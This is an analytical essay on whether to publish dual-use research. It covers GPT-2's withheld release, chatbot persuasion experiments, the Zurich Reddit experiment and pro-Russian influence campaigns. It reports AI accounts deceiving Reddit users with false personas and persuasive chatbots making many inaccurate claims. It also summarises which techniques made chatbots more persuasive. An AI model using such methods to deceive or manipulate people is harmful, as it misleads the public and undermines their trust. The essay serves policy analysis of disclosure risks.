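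OpenAI also wanted to establish a habit of caution. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Others seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a student in Munich promised to release his own copy unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and he changed his mind after talking to researchers. But Clark later suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more replications, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong.

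Time helps only if people use it well. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the public would learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more", but mistrusting everything is a response bias rather than discernment. They also describe more useful training. In one study, untrained online workers did no better than chance at spotting machine-written text, while university students who had first gone through several examples together did much better. In another, a tool that highlighted unexpected words raised people's accuracy from 54% to 72%. Neither study shows that people who spot a machine-written article are less persuaded by it, and labels on AI-written political arguments did not make them less persuasive.

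### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw usually warns the vendor first and publishes the details later. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for this practice. One of the Brown students objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

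Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the comparison holds. Their framework weighs how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. The table applies the framework's four main questions to a software flaw and to a model like Grover.

| Question | Software flaw | Fake-news generator |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Some states might, but most fraudsters couldn't build the model |
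| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes code that exploits the flaw | Easily with a finished model, less so with only a paper |
| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Only partly, because detectors make mistakes and attackers can learn to evade them |
| How costly is it to spread? | Cheap, because software can update automatically | Costly, because platforms must run detectors or millions of people must read differently |

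Defenders may also learn of a technique even if it isn't published. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and is more likely than most attackers to discover it independently, so publication may help Facebook less than it helps a fraudster.

Publication helps attackers most when they are capable enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Suppose 100 people want to post fake reviews. Five could train their own language model, and 60 couldn't run one even if they downloaded it, so releasing a model mainly helps the other 35. If someone then builds a simple website for using the model, most of the 60 enter the zone too. In 2019, Adam King built such a site, TalkToTransformer.com, for the released versions of GPT-2.

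What researchers publish determines who can do something they couldn't do before. A new scientific insight helps experts who couldn't quite have reached it themselves, code helps less skilled programmers, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

Supporters of release often say that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and ask researchers what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is sensible for a shared rule, since otherwise every team could excuse itself by pointing to the next one. But a laboratory acting alone still has to consider what others will do, because its restraint achieves little if they publish a month later.

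The biggest difference from computer security is that a vendor can write one patch and install it on millions of machines, but nobody can do the same for the way people judge messages. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. They tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security. They reasoned from examples, did not measure how much any publication had helped attackers or defenders, and left out the wider benefits of open science.

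### What prebunking would need to do

The break-even rule shows that prebunking protects people much less than a patch protects computers. If a patch reaches 95% of computers and removes the flaw completely, rp is 0.95, and disclosure does more good than harm unless it makes attackers at least 20 times as effective. If a prebunking campaign reached half the population and halved the effect of manipulation on them, rp would be 0.25, and making attackers 33% more effective would cancel the benefit. None of the campaigns described so far has come close to that combination of reach and effect.

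To work like a patch, prebunking would have to change what people believe or do when nobody prompts them, without making them doubt true messages. The protection would also have to last or be easy to renew, reach the people whom manipulators target, and keep working after manipulators had studied it.

Even prebunking that met all these conditions wouldn't justify releasing a generator, because the lessons can be taught without one. Research on detection is a better reason to share a model, and researchers can do much of that work with vetted access.

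### How the fears turned out

Five years later, Clark wrote in *Import AI 375*, an issue of his newsletter, that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with far better systems released much later. He thought the effects had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected, and that the most disruptive use was probably low-grade content written to make money, which OpenAI had not predicted. He also conceded that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings, as the digital rights group EFF had argued at the time.

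Clark gave no figures for misuse, but other evidence fits his account of the timing. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. When a person edited its instructions or selected its best output, its articles were sometimes as persuasive as those by real foreign propagandists. StopFake cites research that found a sharp rise in machine-written news after the release of ChatGPT, particularly on misinformation sites. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted AI writing tools.

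These later events support part of each side's case. Zellers was right that the models of 2019 posed little immediate danger. But he expected serious attackers to train their own models, whereas Clark's account suggests that misuse grew mainly when companies made powerful models easy for anyone to use. Clark admits that OpenAI made a similar mistake by asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do, when few organisations have comparable skills. The people in the Goldilocks zone seem to have mattered more than the most capable attackers either side imagined.

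Withholding a model like GPT-2 would now achieve almost nothing. Clark roughly estimates that the cost of training it fell from $50,000 in 2019 to $250 in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gives a figure of $20, but that seems to be the cost of the smallest version, which OpenAI never withheld. Willison also notes that much larger models were openly available by then. A developer can still limit how much AI helps attackers by withholding a model clearly better than anything people can download, but only until an open model catches up.

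Withholding the model may not be enough to keep that lead. In a later issue of the newsletter, Clark discussed a Microsoft system that can clone a voice from a three-second recording. Microsoft had no plans to release it, but Clark expected others to use the capability soon, because showing that something is possible sometimes spreads a technology more than distributing the research does. If so, even disclosing only that a technique exists can help attackers who have the skill to reproduce it.

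## Publishing what makes chatbots persuasive

Researchers can help manipulators by reporting which methods work, even if they don't release a model. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured what makes a chatbot better at changing political opinions. Regulators and developers need this information, but it would also help anyone who wants to build a propaganda bot.

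### Facts, training and personal data

The three experiments had 76,977 participants in Britain, or 42,357 different people, since many took part more than once. Most participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants' agreement with the position was on average 9.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than that of a control group. A month later, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained.

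The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Sending the reply that a scoring model expects to persuade best (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
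| Giving it information about the user | 0.43 |

The newer GPT-4o and the scoring model are both examples of post-training, the further training that shapes how a trained model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training made chatbots up to 51% more persuasive and that instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. On average, however, the scoring model made the open models about a third more persuasive and the commercial ones about 6% more persuasive.

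Giving a chatbot information about the user never added more than one point, whether it covered only the person's opinion and reasons or also age, party and other traits. But every chatbot could respond to what people said during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the added effect of having this information beforehand. The result may not extend beyond politics, since tailored arguments had a much larger effect on the American investors choosing between drug company shares.

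The best predictor of persuasion was information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions tested, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. With so few sets, the correlation of 0.77 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99), and the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to a direct test. They made chatbots write at the length and speed of human debaters, which cut the number of claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The chatbots' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, from roughly 14. Shorter messages also leave less room for explanation, so the drop in claims may not account for the whole difference.

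When chatbots made more factual claims, they also made more errors. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professionals, judged 81% of all the chatbots' claims in the *Science* study accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a chatbot may use up the reliable facts and move on to weaker material.

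The chatbots' persuasiveness did not seem to come from falsehoods. An open model told to invent information was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. However, this was a weak test, because the instruction to invent raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### What the study made public

The paper's supplement gives the wording of the instructions and explains how the team trained its models. The team also released its analysis code and aggregated data, but withheld the conversations to protect participants' privacy. Its data statement does not mention releasing the scoring model or the retrained chatbots.

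Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive chatbots without the safeguards of commercial ones, perhaps to promote extremism or stir up unrest in a rival country. But they don't consider in the article whether publishing it would help such people. Withholding it in December would have done little to prevent misuse anyway, because a preprint with the same title had been public since July.

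The same findings mean different things to different readers.

| Finding | The public | Regulators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to use facts worked best | A stream of facts may be one-sided or wrong | Tests should measure accuracy as well as persuasion | Ask for facts and skip the psychological techniques |
| Personal data added little | A chatbot without their data can still persuade them | Privacy rules alone would reduce political persuasion only slightly | Don't bother buying the data |
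| A small open model could match a much larger one | Little they can act on | Safeguards on commercial chatbots are not enough | A commercial chatbot may be unnecessary |

The last finding is the most worrying, and it was widely publicised. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that very small, widely available models could become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

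### How much it helped attackers

The evidence for that claim is narrow. The small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but that version was much less persuasive than the March 2025 one. A retrained GPT-4o also scored and chose the small model's replies, so an attacker could not have reproduced the result with the small model alone. A strong open model could probably now do the scoring, but the study did not test this.

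The data is harder to obtain. The researchers trained the scoring model on more than 50,000 conversations, knowing how far each participant's opinion had moved. At £12 an hour, roughly what participants earned in the 2026 experiments, 50,000 sessions of 15 minutes would cost about £150,000. A government or a large campaign could pay that, but few fraudsters could. Unless someone also releases the data or the scoring model, the published method puts few extra people in what Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about GPT-2, called the Goldilocks zone.

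Anyone can easily tell a chatbot to use facts, but people already knew that evidence is persuasive. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding because it means that chatbots have no magic words and rely on the same evidence and arguments as everyone else. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, calls AI effective at persuasion but not extraordinarily so. The 2026 experiments suggest that this is an understatement, since chatbots beat even champion debaters by 4.6 points. Still, the chatbots seem to have won by supplying more information, not by using an unknown technique.

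The instruction to use facts doesn't work on every model either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same wording in two experiments with 19,145 people. Overall, it did no better than just telling the chatbot to persuade. GPT-5 raised the share of people who took its side by about 20 percentage points with the plain instruction, but by only 11 with the instruction to use facts. They report that the instruction to use facts helped Claude and Grok, but by only one to three points. An attacker who copied the instruction without testing it could have made their chatbot less persuasive.

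Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also tested whether human persuaders could learn from the AI, which comes close to measuring attacker uplift directly. They gave 43 elite debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could read the chatbot's instructions, practise against it and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. After the coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

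Before coaching, the debaters had moved opinion by 8.3 points, so the interval runs from a small loss to a gain of about 30%. The study had no group that returned without coaching, so any gain could also reflect practice. Someone running a chatbot also has an easier task than the debaters, because a chatbot can follow the instructions directly and write as fast as needed.

Attackers also need people who are willing to talk to a chatbot. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, a campaign group's chatbot texted more than 1.1 million voters and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A company that runs similar bots told NPR that 10–20% of people who reply exchange ten or more texts (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

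At that rate, the Wisconsin bot would have had 1,000 to 2,000 long conversations. The newest models in Chen and colleagues' experiments won over roughly 15 people in 100. If the bot had been as persuasive, it would have gained 150 to 300 supporters, and making it 27% more persuasive would have added another 40 to 80. Those extra supporters could decide a very close local election, but a campaign would usually gain more by finding more people to talk to.

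Many of those supporters would probably return to their earlier views. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a fraudster who needs only one payment doesn't need the effect to last. In another of their experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

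When the *Science* paper came out, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using chatbots for malicious persuasion on a large scale. The 2026 paper cites reports of covert influence operations that use AI to hold conversations, but does not link them to the earlier research. The *Science* paper probably didn't help most attackers much. It may have been more useful to well-funded groups without a research team, since they could learn from it which methods to pay for and which to skip.

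### What people can do about a flood of facts

The study gives the public less practical help than a prebunking video does. Fearmongering is itself a warning sign, but citing many facts is not, because good advice also contains many facts. Someone who learned to distrust a chatbot for citing 22 facts would also reject the accurate facts.

People are also poor at spotting the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were linked to changes of opinion about as closely as true ones. This is a problem for Stafford's expectation that people will stop trusting models that push lies, because people first have to find out about them.

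Checking a few claims may help. If 30% are wrong, checking three at random will turn up at least one error about two-thirds of the time. But checking won't reveal what the chatbot has left out. The short warning that Orchinik and Rand tested addresses omissions more directly, and the study provides a better basis for such warnings.

Regulators and platforms may be able to do more with the findings. Making the chatbots write at human speed and length removed about 30% of their effect, though slower, shorter replies would also make honest chatbots less useful. Suppose a regulation on political bots achieved the same 30% reduction in half of all manipulative conversations. Then rp in the break-even rule would be 0.15, and publishing the research behind the regulation would do more good than harm if attackers gained less than about 18%. If the only benefit came from one person in a hundred learning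 about the study and becoming half as easy to persuade, the limit would be 0.5%. The case for publication therefore depends mainly on whether regulators and developers use the results.

### The Reddit experiment that stayed unpublished

A team at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, its AI-run accounts posted on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. The forum's moderators said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Some comments also drew on the system's guesses about a user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, based on the user's earlier posts.

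The team told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators asked the university to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit then threatened legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

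The objection was mostly about the lack of consent rather than the risk of teaching manipulators. Participants in the *Science* study, by contrast, had agreed to take part and knew that they might talk to an AI. According to The Decoder, the moderators also feared that publication would encourage more experiments of this kind, but that fear was about what researchers would do. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of posts from the same forum, so it was possible to study the subject without deceiving the forum's users.

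Details of the experiment became public even though the paper was dropped. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* repeated the claim that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans, and Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft online. The moderators released the AI-written comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or a past trauma, and 75% cited outside sources.

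The archive gave the public and attackers plenty of examples, but it doesn't show which model wrote each comment or whether the comment was personalised. It therefore can't show whether the guesses about users' traits made the AI more persuasive, one of the things regulators would most want to know. A full paper could have shown this, although publishing it would have rewarded the team for breaking the forum's rules.

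The revelation may have done some harm too. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, who asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking to people. General warnings about deepfakes similarly make people doubt real videos. Keeping the deception secret would have avoided this doubt, but the people it affected would not have known about it.

### Who should see persuasion research

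AISI now has a policy against sharing transcripts of such conversations with third parties. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues explain that transcripts often contain personal data, and that transcripts labelled with their effect on opinion could help someone train a persuasive model. The *Science* paper had mentioned only privacy. The concern about training is sound, because that paper showed how much more persuasive such data can make a chatbot. The team still published its results, its instructions to the chatbots and 24 example conversations.

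Other researchers release more. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) discusses misuse but comes with all its data and code, along with a demonstration of a simulated person for chatbots to persuade. If such simulations predict real people's reactions well, attackers could test thousands of arguments without paying anyone to take part. Withholding transcripts would then offer much less protection.

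Some AI safety researchers would restrict access further and share improved persuasion tests only with safety bodies. They worry that a manipulator could use an accurate test to learn which changes make a chatbot more persuasive. This is a strong argument for withholding automated tests. The scoring model in the *Science* study was an automated test, and the researchers made chatbots more persuasive by using it to choose replies.

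The argument for secrecy is weaker for general findings and simple instructions. Chen and colleagues had the exact wording of the instruction to use facts, so they could show that it backfires on some models. Fewer people could have found this out if only safety bodies had seen the wording. Secrecy would also require the public to trust those bodies, and AISI belongs to a government that may have its own reasons to persuade people. It seems best to publish findings and instructions, and to give scoring models and marked transcripts only to vetted researchers.

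## Exposing Doppelganger and AI-assisted influence operations

Researchers who publish work on persuasion seldom find out whether manipulators used it. People who expose a live influence operation (a coordinated and usually covert campaign to change what a public believes or does) can at least watch what the operators do next. For one Russian campaign, Doppelganger, leaked files also show that the operators were proud of the publicity.

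### Cloned newspapers

Two Russian contractors, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, launched Doppelganger in 2022. They copied the websites of news outlets such as the *Washington Post* and Germany's *Bild*. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, describes the method in a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). A copied page had a web address that looked right at a glance, and most of its links led to the real outlet. The contractors added one story that gave an event a pro-Russian slant, then linked to the page in social media comments.

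News outlets exposed the campaign almost at once. EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit in Brussels, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, published their own investigations later in 2022. In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 32 web addresses and released internal documents from the campaign. A few weeks later the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper whose site the contractors had copied, reported that an anonymous source had sent it about 3,000 of the Social Design Agency's files. The newspaper shared them with Rid.

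### What the operators made of the publicity

The agency had just over 100 staff, who dealt directly with officials in the Russian presidential administration. They kept a spreadsheet of 163 press reports about their work. They also made the administration a promotional video whose first sentence mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger. In some internal reports, staff boasted of the exposure before giving any figures for what the agency had done. Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client, and that anxious Western coverage gave the agency something impressive to show. He calls the campaign effective, but only because people in the West talked about it so much.

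The files leave little doubt that the agency used the coverage it received to sell itself, but they are weaker evidence that this worked. To prove that exposure kept the campaign going, we would need evidence that officials renewed or raised its funding because of the coverage, and a contractor's sales material can't provide that. The agency also claimed credit so carelessly that Rid doesn't trust its other claims of success.

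In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) similarly conclude that observers had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position. But they also worked from the agency's leaked documents, so the two studies are largely separate readings of the same evidence.

Neither the agency's press cuttings nor its targets were a good measure of its influence. In *'Engineering Human Souls'*, pdjukes describes a leaked document that defined success for the German campaign as the AfD, a far-right party, polling at 20%. Support for parties changes for many reasons, so the agency could have met that target without persuading anyone.

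Rid found only one mention of AI in the leaked files, although the Justice Department's announcement had stressed AI-generated content. The mention was in a June 2023 memo telling staff to run memes through "GPT Chat" in the styles of Monet and Gauguin. Rid assumes that staff also used AI for some of their text, but mistakes and irregular delays in their social media logs suggest that people posted the comments by hand.

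### What exposure cost the operators

Exposure also led to penalties. The table combines those described by Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024) of EU DisinfoLab with the later American seizure.

| Date | Penalty |
|---|---|
| September to November 2022 | *Süddeutsche Zeitung* wins control of a cloned web address |
| July 2023 | EU sanctions seven people and five organisations; *Le Monde* wins control of an address |
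| October 2023 | Arbitrators award an address to the French foreign ministry |
| February 2024 | *Le Parisien* recovers an address |
| March 2024 | US sanctions two people and both contractors |
| September 2024 | US seizes 32 addresses |

Miguel and colleagues judged in May 2024 that such measures had produced "slowdowns rather than shutdowns". The operators found ways round the sanctions, hid their activity better and ended up with more web addresses and adverts than before. Each investigation also used up the small budgets of the organisations that ran it.

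Weak enforcement explains part of this, since publicity can help platforms identify what to remove but can't force them to remove it. EU sanctions freeze a company's assets and forbid transactions with it, yet CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that after the sanctions of July 2023, the agency's adverts drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU and earned Meta at least $338,000. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that pro-Russian advertisers could run misleading political adverts simply by not labelling them as political. It also found that the campaign's content was still on X in November 2024 because X had responded inconsistently to reports of it.

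The Social Design Agency stayed in business after the seizures and the leak. DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025) describes a parallel campaign, Operation Undercut, which used AI-edited videos and images. Investigators have attributed it to at least three sanctioned Russian companies, including the agency. A later leak contains the agency's proposals for campaigns against Armenia, Ukraine, Israel and EU countries, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

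None of this proves that exposure failed, because nobody knows how large Doppelganger would have grown if everyone had ignored it. Rid thinks that announcing that an operation is big and powerful helps its operators win contracts, but that exposing their servers, accounts and web addresses so that others can shut them down makes their work harder. He also suspects that the leak embarrassed the agency in front of its funders.

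### Fakes made for fact-checkers

The agency profited from exposure after the fact, but the people behind Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, appear to have sought it from the start. Agence France-Presse and a research collective called antibot4navalny exposed the campaign in January 2024 under the name Matryoshka, as Recorded Future (2024) recounts. CheckFirst's report *Operation Overload* followed in June. The operators had contacted more than 800 organisations, many of them newsrooms and fact-checkers, and asked them to verify dubious videos, screenshots and pictures of graffiti, all of which the operators had made themselves.

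CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, suggests the requests were meant to waste fact-checkers' time and to prompt debunking articles that would show the false story to people who had never seen it. Indicator found support for the second motive in an email whose sender was very keen for fact-checkers to publish.

Fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe mostly stopped falling for the scheme once they knew about it. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that staff at Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking organisation, took the first few emails for genuine enquiries. Fact-checkers in different countries then compared what they had received and warned one another. They learned to recognise and ignore the emails, which were in English, contained many links and used words such as "scandal" and "shock". This evidence comes from interviews and does not include counts of hours saved or articles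 avoided. But this is a rare case of people acting differently after learning how a manipulation worked, without a researcher prompting them.

The operators carried on after September 2024, and investigators recorded more than 700 further emails and nearly 600 fabricated items on Telegram, X, Bluesky and TikTok, according to CheckFirst's third report on the operation. As with Doppelganger, the platforms responded differently. Researchers quoted in WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* said Bluesky had suspended 65% of the fake accounts, while X had taken little action.

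### Strategic silence

If operators want attention, journalists could refuse to give it. The media scholar Whitney Phillips argues that manipulators depend on attention and that even hostile coverage supplies it. Joan Donovan and danah boyd use the term "strategic silence" for an editor's decision to withhold coverage that would spread a harmful message, as many editors do with the details of suicides. They want editors to choose deliberately what they amplify, not to stay silent about everything.

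The argument is strongest when a fake has few readers. Suppose 2,000 people have seen a cloned news story, and a newspaper with a million readers then reports on it. If one reader in 500 believes the false claim as a result, the newspaper has misled 2,000 people, as many as saw the fake. The newspaper could reduce that risk by describing the cloned site without repeating its story, but its report would still give the operators another press cutting to show their client.

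Not publicising these operations, however, leaves platforms and targets unprepared. Reports by Meta and Viginum, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, prompted sanctions on the people behind Doppelganger. If the fact-checking organisations that received Operation Overload's emails had kept quiet, each would have had to work out the trick alone.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different audiences. The harm from amplification comes mostly from telling the general public, while much of the benefit of exposure comes from telling people who can remove an account or reject a fake. Rid proposes matching the audience to the operation. Specialists would learn about every operation, somewhat larger audiences about some, and readers of national newspapers only about those that put somebody at serious risk. He thinks exposing too little and exposing too much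 both help the adversary.

This seems the best policy based on the evidence from these two campaigns, but it depends on people trusting the specialists. Quinta Jurecic, who interviewed Rid, pointed out that many Americans have lost faith in the institutions that would make these decisions. If they discovered that experts had kept a foreign campaign from them, they might trust those institutions even less. Journalists and researchers can also benefit from publicity, since an alarming story can bring readers or funding.

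### What AI companies disclose

AI companies can see parts of an influence operation that nobody else can, because operators use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda. OpenAI has published reports on such misuse since 2024. One of the most detailed, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one campaign from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They appear to have controlled a self-styled research platform in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman called Mia Clark. Its local employees seem not to have known they were working for Russians. The operation's main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

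The operators claimed that in May 2026 they used a fake email address to pose as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording released during protests in Bolivia, in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off the water supply to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim.

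The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They pitched the articles to editors under seven invented names, and about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of them. A researcher at Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

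OpenAI disclosed the campaigns' goals, false identities, working methods and apparent reach. It did not tie the Russian accounts to a particular government agency, and it could not identify the commercial actor that seemed to be behind the Iranian ones. In most cases it did not see the Russian operators use its models to make campaign material, so it could say little about how they made that material. They may have used other companies' models, but OpenAI cannot check this.

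Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's private logs, and the company sometimes has a stake in the subject. In June 2026 it exposed an influence campaign of Chinese origin that criticised American data centres. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI was not a neutral party, because it has been raising money to build data centres. However, OpenAI did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres.

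These reports only give examples. An attacker could learn from them that a front organisation can hire staff who don't know whom they work for, or that small outlets accept articles from strangers. OpenAI also states that, of the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts, which could help an attacker decide where to spend money. A state agency would hardly need this advice, since according to Rid journalists were already the most important audience for such operations during the Cold War, but a commercial newcomer might get some use from it.

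### How many people the campaigns reached

Most of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI exposed reached almost nobody. OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity that stays on one platform without spreading) to 6, and few score above 2. The table shows ratings from 2026, including one for a campaign of Chinese origin that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs".

| Campaign | Rating | Reach |
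|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | 1 | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Iranian social media comments | 2 | Little engagement |
| Iranian articles | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, often with few reactions from readers |
| Russian front organisation | 5 | News coverage, fact-checks and official denials in several countries |

Even a large follower count can be misleading. In another campaign, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers. It had started in 2014 under a different name and had been silent for years, so the operators had probably taken it over, in which case its followers had never chosen to hear from them.

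Access to an audience explains the differences in reach better than AI does. The Iranian operators used AI for both their comments and their articles, but only the articles reached much of an audience, because editors published them. Ben Nimmo, who investigates these campaigns for OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that AI makes content easier to produce but doesn't solve the problem of putting it in front of people (Michigan Public, 2024). The two campaigns of October 2026 got round that problem by using the audiences of real news outlets.

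High ratings could help influence operators promote their work. News coverage and official denials reasonably count as signs of reach, since they show that a story has spread. But the Social Design Agency also collected news coverage to impress its client, and a contractor could now cite OpenAI's rating of its campaign as 5 out of 6, the highest rating the company had given. The Russian operators were already taking credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned readers not to accept their claims at face value.

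None of the ratings measures persuasion, and an article that hundreds of people read may change no one's mind. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

The pattern suggests that the disclosures would most benefit the editors whom operators pitch to. Suppose a warning reached 60% of these editors, who then rejected half of the false pitches they would otherwise have accepted. In the break-even rule, rp would be 0.3, and the warning would do more good than harm unless it made the operators about 43% more effective. These figures are invented, and operators could turn to other outlets. But a few hundred editors are much easier to reach than a whole population, and they can act on a warning by checking whether an author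 exists.

### Whether operators adapt, copy or stop

Operators clearly change their methods after exposure, but it is much harder to show that exposure caused the changes. CheckFirst reported during the American presidential campaign that Operation Overload had turned to the United States and added fake TikTok videos and magazine covers since the first report on it. A pro-Russian operation would probably have targeted that election anyway, and many ordinary advertisers have also taken up short videos. Doppelganger gives better evidence of a response, because its operators registered extra web addresses to replace the ones they lost.

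Some operators also come back. OpenAI's June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports the return of STORM-2035, an Iranian operation. In 2025 OpenAI also found renewed activity from Stop News, a Russian operation it had reported on in 2024, which now put more emphasis on short videos. The October 2025 edition links an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. That actor may have switched to Anthropic's models after losing access to OpenAI's, or may have been using both all along.

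An AI company can't easily tell whether an operator has given up. If the accounts vanish, their owners may have stopped, or they may have downloaded an open model, which they can run without any company logging their use. Doppelganger and Operation Overload both outlived several rounds of exposure. The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* argues that American efforts have not deterred the country's adversaries, who have instead refined their techniques. But the famous cases may make exposure look less effective than it is, because a campaign that ended after its first exposure would attract less notice than one that continued.

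*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a review for a NATO-accredited research centre, found hardly any research on how takedowns, sanctions and prosecutions affect adversaries' decisions. Some evidence suggests that these measures reduce the spread of content for a while and make operations more expensive, but it is uncertain whether they discourage future operations.

An operator who changes a web address after losing the old one has adapted to a defence without making attackers in general more capable. Copying could create attacker uplift if a second group took up a technique it had read about, but the accounts of Doppelganger and Operation Overload document no such case. A resemblance between two campaigns is not enough to establish copying. Propagandists were already cloning news outlets during the Cold War, for instance, so whoever clones another newspaper may not have got the idea from EU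 DisinfoLab's reports.

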